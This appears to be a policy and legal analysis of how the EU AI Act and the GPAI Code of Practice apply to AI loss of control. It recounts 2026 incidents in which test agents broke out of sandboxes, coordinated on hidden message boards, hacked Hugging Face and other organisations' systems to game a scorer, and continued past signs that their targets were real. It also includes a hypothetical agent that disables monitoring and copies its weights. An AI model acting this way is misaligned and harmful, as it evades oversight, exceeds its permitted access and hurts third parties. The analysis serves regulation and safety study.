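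The Code goes further on security than the Act's short cybersecurity duty. It counts AI models among possible insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees, and lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) as a measure against a model copying out its own weights. A company that deviates from the listed measures must achieve the same goal another way. However, the Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This makes sense for theft, because few thieves would want a model worse than one they can get for free, but it makes less sense for a model that escapes by itself, because a better public model does nothing to contain it.

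Finally, the company sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. It includes the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, plus any record of a test run that materially affected the company's understanding of a risk. An official could read what Tern did on some of those networks, which is much better evidence than a summary score.

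The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim one without delay. The company does not need the Office's approval to release the model, so an official who thinks the one-half threshold far too lenient might not see the test results until the day customers get access to Tern.

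For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, and must also revise it when something undermines its reasoning. If Tern disabled a hospital's monitoring and an engineer restored it just in time to prevent harm to patients, that near miss would require a revision. Serious incidents have separate and much shorter reporting deadlines.

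A later version, Tern 2, might get lighter treatment as a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, it must score no higher than the earlier model on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models, including in propensities, that would materially increase the risk. A qualifying model doesn't need independent external testing. This is one of the weaker parts of the Code for misalignment, because benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do, and a company that runs fewer tests could miss a change in what the model tends to do.

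The company can also raise the tier 3 threshold just as Tern 2 approaches it, though it would have to record the change and the reason in a changelog that goes to the Office. Letting companies set their own thresholds is defensible while nobody knows the right ones, and the developer usually knows its model best. But the company loses money when a threshold delays a release, which gives it an incentive to set lenient ones. The main check on that incentive is an official who compares companies' tiers and objects to the lenient ones.

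### Frameworks in the companies' own terms

Some developers have organised their documents around the Code. One developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (November 2025) has four primary risk categories: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An official can therefore go straight to the part on loss of control. The framework covers models that the company develops, puts on the market or only uses itself.

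OpenAI and Anthropic had safety policies before the Code was final, as Soder and Prović note, but in the spring of 2025 neither policy had a category called loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and left autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards for further research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work lined up with the Code.

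The labels matter less than what the thresholds measure. The Code lists self-improvement and automated research as sources of loss-of-control risk, so a threshold for either covers part of that risk. Such a threshold would miss Tern, which is no better at AI research than its predecessor but is dangerous because it can switch off its monitoring programs. To meet the Code, a company with categories like these would also need measurable tiers for evading oversight.

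### Signatories, refusals and the Code's legal force

Following the Code creates no legal presumption of compliance. However, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. In its invitation to sign, the Commission promised that, for signatories, it would focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

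If Tern's developer signed the Code and then never defined any tiers, the Commission would still have to show a breach of Article 55 before it could fine the company. But because the company had relied on the Code to show compliance, it would need other evidence that it had assessed and mitigated the risk, and would have to find it during an investigation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code is one option for regulators after the recent incidents.

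Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. The European Commission's list had 28 names in April 2026 and 21 in September. It had lost eight little-known firms, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, and gained one name. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI remained. The lower total probably makes no difference to loss of control, because the safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models. Its drafters meant it to cover between 5 and 15 providers at a time, according to Soder and Prović.

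Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter contains the four specified risks, so xAI has made the same commitments on loss of control as OpenAI or Google. For transparency and copyright, it has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. For any model with systemic risk, it still has to show by other means that it assesses and mitigates that risk, but it doesn't have to use the Code's four categories or define tiers. Unlike a signatory, it could also argue that loss of control is not a systemic risk of its model. The Commission would cite Recital 110 in response and could point to the Code as evidence of what careful developers do. Soder and Prović expect providers that comply by other means to face closer scrutiny, and they read the Code as a guide to how the Commission will interpret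 the Act. The Code's definition of loss of control could therefore influence a case against a company that didn't sign it.

Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the September list. The Act covers any models they place on the EU market, but they have not promised to send the AI Office a Framework or a Model Report, so the Office has to ask for the information that signatories have agreed to provide unprompted.

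## The Hugging Face attack and whether the Act covers models in testing

OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. A year later it had the kind of escape that the Code asks signatories to plan for. Because OpenAI never meant to sell the model mainly responsible, lawyers now disagree about whether the AI Act covered the event.

### The attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of test tasks in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and it worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards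 used in its products to measure the most the models could do.

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to a training run in May, when an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents began answering notes left there, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. On 27 June an alert led one internal team to a test run in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the team advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The managers who dealt with the crash had not understood that agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

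By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them. The next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. By 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had run code on 41 of its production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

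METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but could not identify it, so part of the reason the attack ended is still unknown.

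OpenAI learned of all this late. Hugging Face published an account of the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's investigation began after an alert on 19 July about a different intrusion, in which agents had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Staff connected the two intrusions on 20 July, and the company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack.

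METR estimates that that model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. The other 5 per cent or so were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The legal argument depends largely on this split.

### What drove the agents

The agents had been given tasks that many of them could not do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and some of those may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account, gives the share of tasks discussed on the message board that came from this unsolved set as 93 per cent. Since the set made up only 22 per cent of the total, the concentration is striking:

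(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden strings, which would have earned full marks if submitted. But the published ExploitGym paper led them to expect a second check on how they had obtained the strings, which OpenAI's version of the test did not have. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. OpenAI's technical report gives more weight to a search for ready-made solutions, although its shorter account agrees that reasoning about the scorer led many agents to continue. In both explanations the agents were trying to pass the test, and the attack did not improve any agent's score. The case resembles the coin experiment more than a rebellion, because training had rewarded something close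 to what the developer wanted and the difference mattered.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face lay outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although the board was busy with break-ins. METR searched its full set of transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so.

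OpenAI names four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating to earn reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. OpenAI also reviewed old training records and found that probing of off-limits systems had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. OpenAI is the only source for these training findings, because METR's agreement with the company did not cover training.

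METR's report is the best outside check on these events, but OpenAI set limits on it. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information, though METR states that nothing important was removed without a note saying so. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They warn that it made errors and may have been too charitable to the agents.

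### Anthropic's three breaches

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to check its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

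The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which they attack a fictional company to find a hidden piece of data. They were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's models did not have to break out of their environment.

| Model | What it reached | What it did when signs appeared that the target was real |
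|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | One organisation's credentials and several hundred rows of its data, over four runs | Recognised the systems as real and continued |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, one of them at a security company | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation and continued |
| An internal research model | One company's online application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

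Mythos 5's reasoning treated the date on the systems, 2026, as evidence that somebody had staged them.

Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models carried out the assigned task under a false belief about where they were. That is a fair account of the internal research model and mostly works for Mythos 5, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 kept going because it took the real company to be part of the exercise, but elsewhere in the same post attributes that rationalisation to only two of the four runs. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the milder description. It was discussing an independent review with METR at the time.

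Soares reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test, partly by guessing credentials.

### How far these events count as loss of control

The Hugging Face attack meets the Code's definition of loss of control because humans losing the ability to reliably direct a model is enough to meet it. The instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program, but about 700 agents attacked another company instead. OpenAI tried to correct the situation on 5 and 6 July by revoking credentials and rebuilding the server, but the agents were communicating again within three days.

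It is less clear whether OpenAI also lost the ability to shut the agents down. The agents ran on its computers, and it halted the tests soon after it began to investigate. But between 8 and 19 July, nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to halt. The ability to shut agents down is not very reliable if somebody must first notice the problem, particularly when the attack is over before anyone does.

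The attack does not meet the strict definition of loss of control used by Bengio and his co-authors. On the graded scale, it would rate as fairly severe but short-lived.

The Anthropic cases are weaker examples. The testers set no limits on where the models could look for the data, and failing to give proper directions is different from having a model ignore them. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the breaches. The Opus 4.7 case comes nearest to the Code's definition, since a developer would want a model to stop when it reached a stranger's database even if nobody had told it to. The other two cases fit better as near misses, or as misconfigured tests with real victims.

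The classification is not decisive for a regulator, because even a careless test of a capable model could meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. Whether the Act applies to tests is a harder question.

### What the Act exempts

Article 2(8) exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a company places the AI system or model on the market or puts it into service. The activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

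The exception for real-world testing may not cover the attack, even though it reached another company's production servers. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. OpenAI planned no trial of that kind, and it is not obvious that legislators meant the exception to include a laboratory test that became a real-world event by accident.

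Much therefore depends on when a company places a model on the market. The Act defines this as the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Offering a chatbot to customers in Spain counts, and so does giving European developers paid or free access to the model behind it. An escape does not meet the definition, because nobody has supplied the model.

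Companies also use models in-house, sometimes for months before release. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. If a developer used an unreleased model to write and maintain the code of a chatbot with customers across Europe, that use would seem essential to the service, and the developer could not easily rely on this exclusion.

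OpenAI's research model is harder to classify. A small group of researchers used it, which suggests internal use. But its agents took over the accounts of Hugging Face users and read private data, so the Commission could argue that they affected people's rights. METR also left open whether the model contributed to commercial ones, for example by generating training data. If it did, it looks more like part of how OpenAI makes its products. However, the recital only identifies uses that should be free of the duties, and it doesn't follow that every other use counts as placing a model on the market.

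OpenAI might also invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models that a developer has built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. That exemption would be hard for OpenAI to claim, because its research is largely meant to improve its products.

### The Commission's reading

In the Commission's view, the Act's duties apply from the start of a model's lifecycle. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. They define the lifecycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land), the long first stage of training on large amounts of text. *EU Commission* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick, explains that anything the original developer does to the model after that, including fine-tuning it for a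 special purpose, belongs to the same lifecycle and never produces a new model.

The guidelines draw on the Act's preamble. Another law firm, Freshfields, points to Recitals 114 and 115, under which providers of models with systemic risk should assess risks and protect the model throughout its lifecycle. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says that once a model qualifies as general-purpose, the duties apply from the start of pre-training.

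The articles also give the Commission some support. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Article 52 usually requires a provider to notify the Commission long before release. Neither provision would make much sense if the Act could not apply before release.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, has described the position differently. The New Indian Express reported in October 2026 that he said the law can be "enforced against any provider, starting from the testing phase", if the provider experiences a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. He mentioned cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse.

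Under the guidelines, duties exist throughout training whether or not anything goes wrong, while Regnier makes enforcement depend on an effect in Europe. The two positions can be reconciled if the duty always exists and the Commission acts on it only once there are consequences in Europe. But Article 2(8) contains no exception for tests that go wrong and affect the market. The closest provision is the definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market, but it describes which risks a provider must manage, not when a company becomes subject to the Act.

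The guidelines are not legally binding, as LexisNexis' *EU AI Act GPAI guidelines* (2025) notes, but they show how the Commission interprets the Act and will form the basis of its enforcement. A company that disagrees can take the matter to the Court of Justice, which does not have to defer to the guidelines.

### The case against that reading

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how the AI Office can use its powers before a developer has finished testing a model. He described the Act as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market. Such a law sets conditions for selling a product, and is much less useful when a model that was never a product causes harm during development.

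Four members of the European Parliament go further. They warn of "legislative gaps" and argue that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase", leaving Europeans unprotected. One of them, Brando Benifei, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Weeks earlier he had told Soares that the AI Office could obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict or recall dangerous models "placed on the EU market". His two statements are compatible because of that last qualification.

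Their reading is closer to the plain text. Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing and development, and it covers AI models as well as AI systems. If the duties applied in full from the first day of pre-training, the exemption would seem to have no effect for general-purpose models, and courts are reluctant to adopt an interpretation that makes a provision pointless. The Commission can't rely on the lifecycle recitals alone, because a recital cannot override an article.

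But a strict version of this reading also fails. A company can't evaluate a model's dangers on the day it releases the model, and under the Act it is plainly meant to have done so by then. The most natural way to give both sets of provisions some effect is to exempt a model while it is in testing, but require the company to show, when it places the model on the market, that it assessed and reduced the risks that arose during development. Harshvardhan Pandit makes a similar argument in The New Indian Express, that developers must have dealt with a model's safety risks before they release it.

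On that reading, the Commission would have no authority to stop a bad test run. It could demand an account of the run only later, and only if the model reaches the market.

### Three kinds of model

The dispute matters more for some models than for others, and by mid-October 2026 it had become a practical question. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

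The case for applying the Act is clearest for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model was on the EU market when the July tests began, the Article 2(8) exemption no longer applied, because it covers only activity before release. OpenAI could object that the version it tested, which lacked the usual safeguards, was never on the market. That objection is weak because the filters around a model are not part of the model, and the guidelines treat later changes by the same developer as part of one lifecycle. Gori and the MEPs do not dispute this result.

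Sol's share of the attack was small but not trivial. OpenAI reports that one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face production server and that another copied some private data into a public dataset. This gives the Commission grounds to investigate that nobody can seriously contest. It could hardly investigate what Sol's agents did on the message board without learning what the other 95 per cent were doing there.

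How the Act applies to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 depends on whether each model was on the EU market on the day of the breach. The earliest breaches were in April.

OpenAI's research model and Anthropic's are both unreleased models from providers that have other models on the market. The Commission would say that OpenAI is already a provider and that the research model's lifecycle began with its pre-training. OpenAI would answer that the Act's duties apply to each model separately. It is the provider of Sol, but it has not placed the research model on the market and never intended to, so there is no release that could trigger duties covering the model's earlier development.

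OpenAI has the stronger argument if the model is purely a prototype. The Commission's chances improve if it can link the prototype to a product on sale. Under the guidelines, an internal model and a commercial one count as the same model if they come from the same large pre-training run, however differently the company trained them afterwards. This rule might matter for the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Some of the agents involved came from another internal model, which OpenAI describes as belonging to the same family as Astra but with different later training. If "family" means a shared pre-training run, the guidelines would treat that internal model as an early stage of Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September. But OpenAI calls it a distinct model, and later training shapes much of a model's behaviour, so the company could reasonably object to being held accountable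 for what the internal model did.

The Commission has a less direct route that doesn't require the Act to apply to the prototype. OpenAI has to assess the risks of the models it sells, including risks that come from how it develops them. If the same training methods rewarded cheating in the prototype, the Commission can ask whether they did so in Sol. It would then be using the prototype as evidence about a product. This gets the Commission information, but it isn't clear that it also lets the Commission order OpenAI to shut the prototype down. The power to restrict or recall a model from the EU market doesn't help when the model isn't on that market. Pandit points out that even with released models, a provider can say that it has switched to a different one. He would like regulators to spell out what they can require instead, perhaps including limits on internet access until a company has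 fixed the problem.

Suppose a well-funded laboratory in California trains a very capable agent for two years without putting anything on the market, and the agent escapes and disrupts a port in Rotterdam. Regnier's formula covers "any provider", but the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, which this company has not done. Unless the company was preparing a European release, the lifecycle argument doesn't help either, because there is no provider for the duties to bind.

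The Commission might turn to another part of the Act, which covers companies outside the EU when people use the output of their AI systems inside it. But calling an attack on a port "use" of an output would be a stretch, and the duties on systemic risk fall on the providers of models in any case. The MEPs are right that there is a gap here. The gap is narrow for now, since the companies known to train the most capable models also sell them. It would widen if a company decided that its best model was worth more kept in-house than sold.

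Other EU laws still apply, as Article 2(8) requires and as Pandit notes for cybersecurity and data protection, but they cover only parts of the problem. A data protection authority can investigate the loss of personal data in Rotterdam. The EU's directive on attacks against computer systems covers intentional break-ins, and nobody at the laboratory intended one. Neither data protection law nor the directive gives officials a reason to examine how the company trained its agent.

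### The shelved liability rules

The MEPs' complaint also concerns the victims. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm an AI system did. In those cases, victims would not have had to use the workings of a model to show how the fault led to the harm. Without the directive, claimants depend on national law, which usually makes them prove both the fault and that it caused the harm.

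The directive probably wouldn't have helped much in a case like Hugging Face's. Its presumption still required a fault, meaning the breach of a duty of care. If the AI Act doesn't apply to models in testing, a victim would have had to show a breach of a duty outside the Act. The MEPs' argument is stronger for released models, where the duties are clear and the difficulty is proving what went wrong.

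The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It has the same weakness, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market. Discussing the directive with Soares, Gori said that a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. With AI, he said, it is unclear whether that should be enough or whether somebody should examine what the company did to prevent it. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it.

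Such a company would have to sue under national law and show that the developer had been careless. The best evidence would be in the developer's own logs, such as the record of the 27 June alert and the advice to let the test continue. Those details are public because OpenAI chose to publish them.

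## The RubyGems and DseWiki incidents and the duty to report

The evidence of an escape is usually in the developer's own logs, which creates the same difficulty for the AI Office as for a victim who wants to sue. The Act deals with this through a duty to report serious incidents. Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay", but sets no number of days.

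Two incidents began in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack. In one, agents turned a German website called DseWiki into a message board. In the other, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Whether OpenAI had to report either incident to the Office depends on what counts as a serious incident under the Act.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), as quoted in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, a malfunction of an AI system, or another incident involving one, is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in at least one of four harms:

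- (a) someone's death, or serious damage to their health;
- (b) disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- (c) a breach of an obligation that EU law imposes to protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The same definition applies to the separate reporting duty that Article 73 places on makers of high-risk systems. It fits that duty better because it refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 binds the providers of models. In practice this rarely matters for loss of control, because a model that can act on the world does so through software and tools, and together they form an AI system under the Act. The mismatch could matter if a thief stole a model's weights, since no system would have malfunctioned. It could also matter when another firm built the system. If a hospital's scheduling software went wrong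 because of the model inside it, the software company would probably notice before the model's developer did.

The requirement of harm is a bigger problem. It makes sense for medical devices, because regulators find defective products through reports of injuries. But suppose an agent escaped its test environment and ran for a month on rented servers, and nobody could direct it or shut it down. The Office would want to know while there was still time to act. Yet if the agent hadn't hurt anyone, the developer could say that no serious incident had occurred. The definition includes malfunctions that lead to harm "indirectly", but the harm must still occur.

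The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents for high-risk systems, but stated that the draft does not cover the duty of general-purpose model providers. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that, under the draft, infringements of fundamental rights are reportable only if they significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale, as when recruitment software discriminates. If the Commission applied the same test to models, an incident in which an agent read a few hundred people's private records might not be reportable.

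### The Code's deadlines

Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) fills in the missing number of days by setting a deadline for the initial report that depends on the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within | Counterpart in Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | (b) |
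| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying out of model weights | 5 days | None |
| Death | 10 days | (a) |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | (a), (c), (d) |

The Code covers a model that copies out its own weights. Its definition includes any access to weights in their secure storage, or transfer of them, by the model itself or by an unauthorised person, so a model that opened the files without sending them anywhere would also meet it.

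However, the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions where the two conflict, and Article 3(49) has no category for cybersecurity breaches. Suppose Tern, the invented coding agent, copied its weights to a rented server and engineers deleted the copy three days later, before it had done anything. Tern's developer could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that cause one of the Act's four harms, and that this one caused none. The Commission would answer that it would be odd for the drafters to name weight copying specifically if companies could ignore idle copies. It might add that a company that loses control of its most valuable asset suffers serious harm to its own property. The Commission's reading is more natural for a signatory of the Code. But a fine would still require a breach of Article 55, so the Act's narrower definition would matter most when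 the two sides were already in dispute.

The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. It doesn't need proof that the model caused the harm, only a suspicion that it is reasonably likely to have done so. If Tern's developer found the copied weights on 1 March, it would have to submit an initial report by 6 March, covering the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. It would then have to send an update every four weeks until the incident was resolved, with the first due by 3 April. If it resolved the incident on 20 April, the final report, including a root cause analysis, would be due by 19 June.

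The deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, which is fair to companies but means that poor monitoring delays the report. OpenAI's staff connected the Hugging Face break-in to their own agents on 20 July. A report that met the five-day deadline could therefore have reached the Office as late as 25 July, 12 days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and four days after OpenAI's public announcement. To make companies less likely to miss incidents, the drafters had signatories look for them in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easy for users and downstream firms to contact them.

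The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases, though the firm says nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice.

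### A message board on a German website

DseWiki is a collaborative site meant for human software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, reconstructed this activity. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) gives their count as 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, or about 277 edits a day.

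It isn't certain that OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident. When asked about DseWiki on 7 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it, but he would not give the date. Infobae has the same account in nearly the same words, so the two accounts probably rest on one source. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack but not the use of the German site.

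Regnier's quoted words do not identify the incident. If he was referring to the Hugging Face report, the accounts are consistent, but he may equally have meant a report on DseWiki that Euractiv did not know about. Article 55 makes the information that providers submit confidential, so the public can't easily check and depends on what a spokesman chooses to confirm.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the Act may not have required the report. His article appeared on the website of a company that sells AI Act training, which is not a strong authority, but the definition supports him well if the report was about DseWiki.

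### The software registry

Ruby programmers use RubyGems to publish and download packages of code. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. The Brussels Times, citing figures from Ruby Central, which runs the registry, reports that RubyGems stopped accepting new users on 12 May, reopened four days later, and deleted over 500 malicious files.

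OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the platform. It told the news agency AFP that they had done so to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information. The company said it had been unable to confirm the claim about exploiting vulnerabilities.

The AI Office knew about the incident by 18 September and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had submitted no formal report. Earlier that month the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty fairly narrowly, which seems right, though a narrow interpretation isn't necessarily wrong.

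### Applying the definition

In all three events, an AI system did something its developer had not intended, so each was an incident or malfunction. The table compares each event with the four kinds of harm.

| Harm in Article 3(49) | DseWiki | RubyGems | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Death or serious harm to health | No | No | No |
| (b) Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No | No, the halt lasted four days | No |
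| (c) Infringement of fundamental-rights law | No sign of it | No sign of it | Arguable, through private data |
| (d) Serious harm to property or the environment | Unlikely | Possible, if the agents spread malicious files | Probable |
| Reportable under the Act? | Probably not | Depends on disputed facts | Probably |

For Hugging Face, harm to property is the most promising ground. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and took private code. The definition leaves open whether "property" includes software and data, but a court would have little reason to exclude things that companies buy, sell and protect from theft. Harm to fundamental rights would be harder to establish. EU data protection law protects a fundamental right, and the agents read private data. But this ground requires that someone infringed an obligation, and an agent has no legal obligations. The Commission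 would have to show that OpenAI infringed one, for instance by obtaining personal data without a legal basis, or that Hugging Face failed to secure the data. If the Commission also applied the large-scale test from its draft guidance, it would need to know how many people the agents' activity affected.

The four-day halt at RubyGems doesn't meet the requirement of irreversible disruption, even if a registry that many programs rely on counts as critical infrastructure. The malicious files matter more, because the harm to property could be serious if OpenAI's agents uploaded them and they damaged other people's computers. If the agents only fetched public information, no harm on the list occurred.

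OpenAI is best placed to know which happened, and it also decides whether to report. Its statement that it could not confirm the allegation is not a complete defence for a company that has signed the Code, because a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to start the reporting period. But a company that finds the researchers' evidence unconvincing can decide that its suspicion isn't reasonable, and the Office would have to investigate to show otherwise.

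The DseWiki incident is the one most clearly located in the EU, and it caused the least harm of the listed kinds. The cleanup covered several thousand pages, which is a nuisance for a small site but hardly serious harm to property. Under the Code, the probing of security flaws might have called for a report within five days if it had led to a serious breach.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the Commission's draft guidance assumes one system and one occurrence. Some harms come from many systems reacting to one another, as when pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market pushed prices up without any agreement between the sellers. Each DseWiki agent did little on its own, but OpenAI could add their actions together because they all appear to have belonged to it. If agents from five companies had shared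 the message board, each developer might have regarded its own share as trivial. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a signatory to report when its model's involvement led to the harm, even indirectly.

### Why the next escape may not be reportable

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Lawfare, 2026), Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not require reports of future incidents. The Act's definition supports their argument, because small changes to the facts would have changed the legal result.

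If the agents had gained the same access to Hugging Face's servers without copying or damaging anything, OpenAI's control over them would have been just as poor, but the harm to property would have shrunk to the cost of the clean-up. Hugging Face would still have had to rebuild its systems and change its passwords, so the Commission could argue that this cost was serious. That argument would be harder to win if the servers had belonged to a larger company with good backups.

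If only OpenAI's unreleased research model had taken part, and no GPT-5.6 Sol agents, OpenAI could have relied on the exemption for models in testing to deny that it owed a report. The Code's commitment covers incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which supports reporting, but the Code can't override the exemption.

Hugging Face also noticed the attack, whereas the organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its own breaches had not noticed them. A developer cannot report an escape it does not know about.

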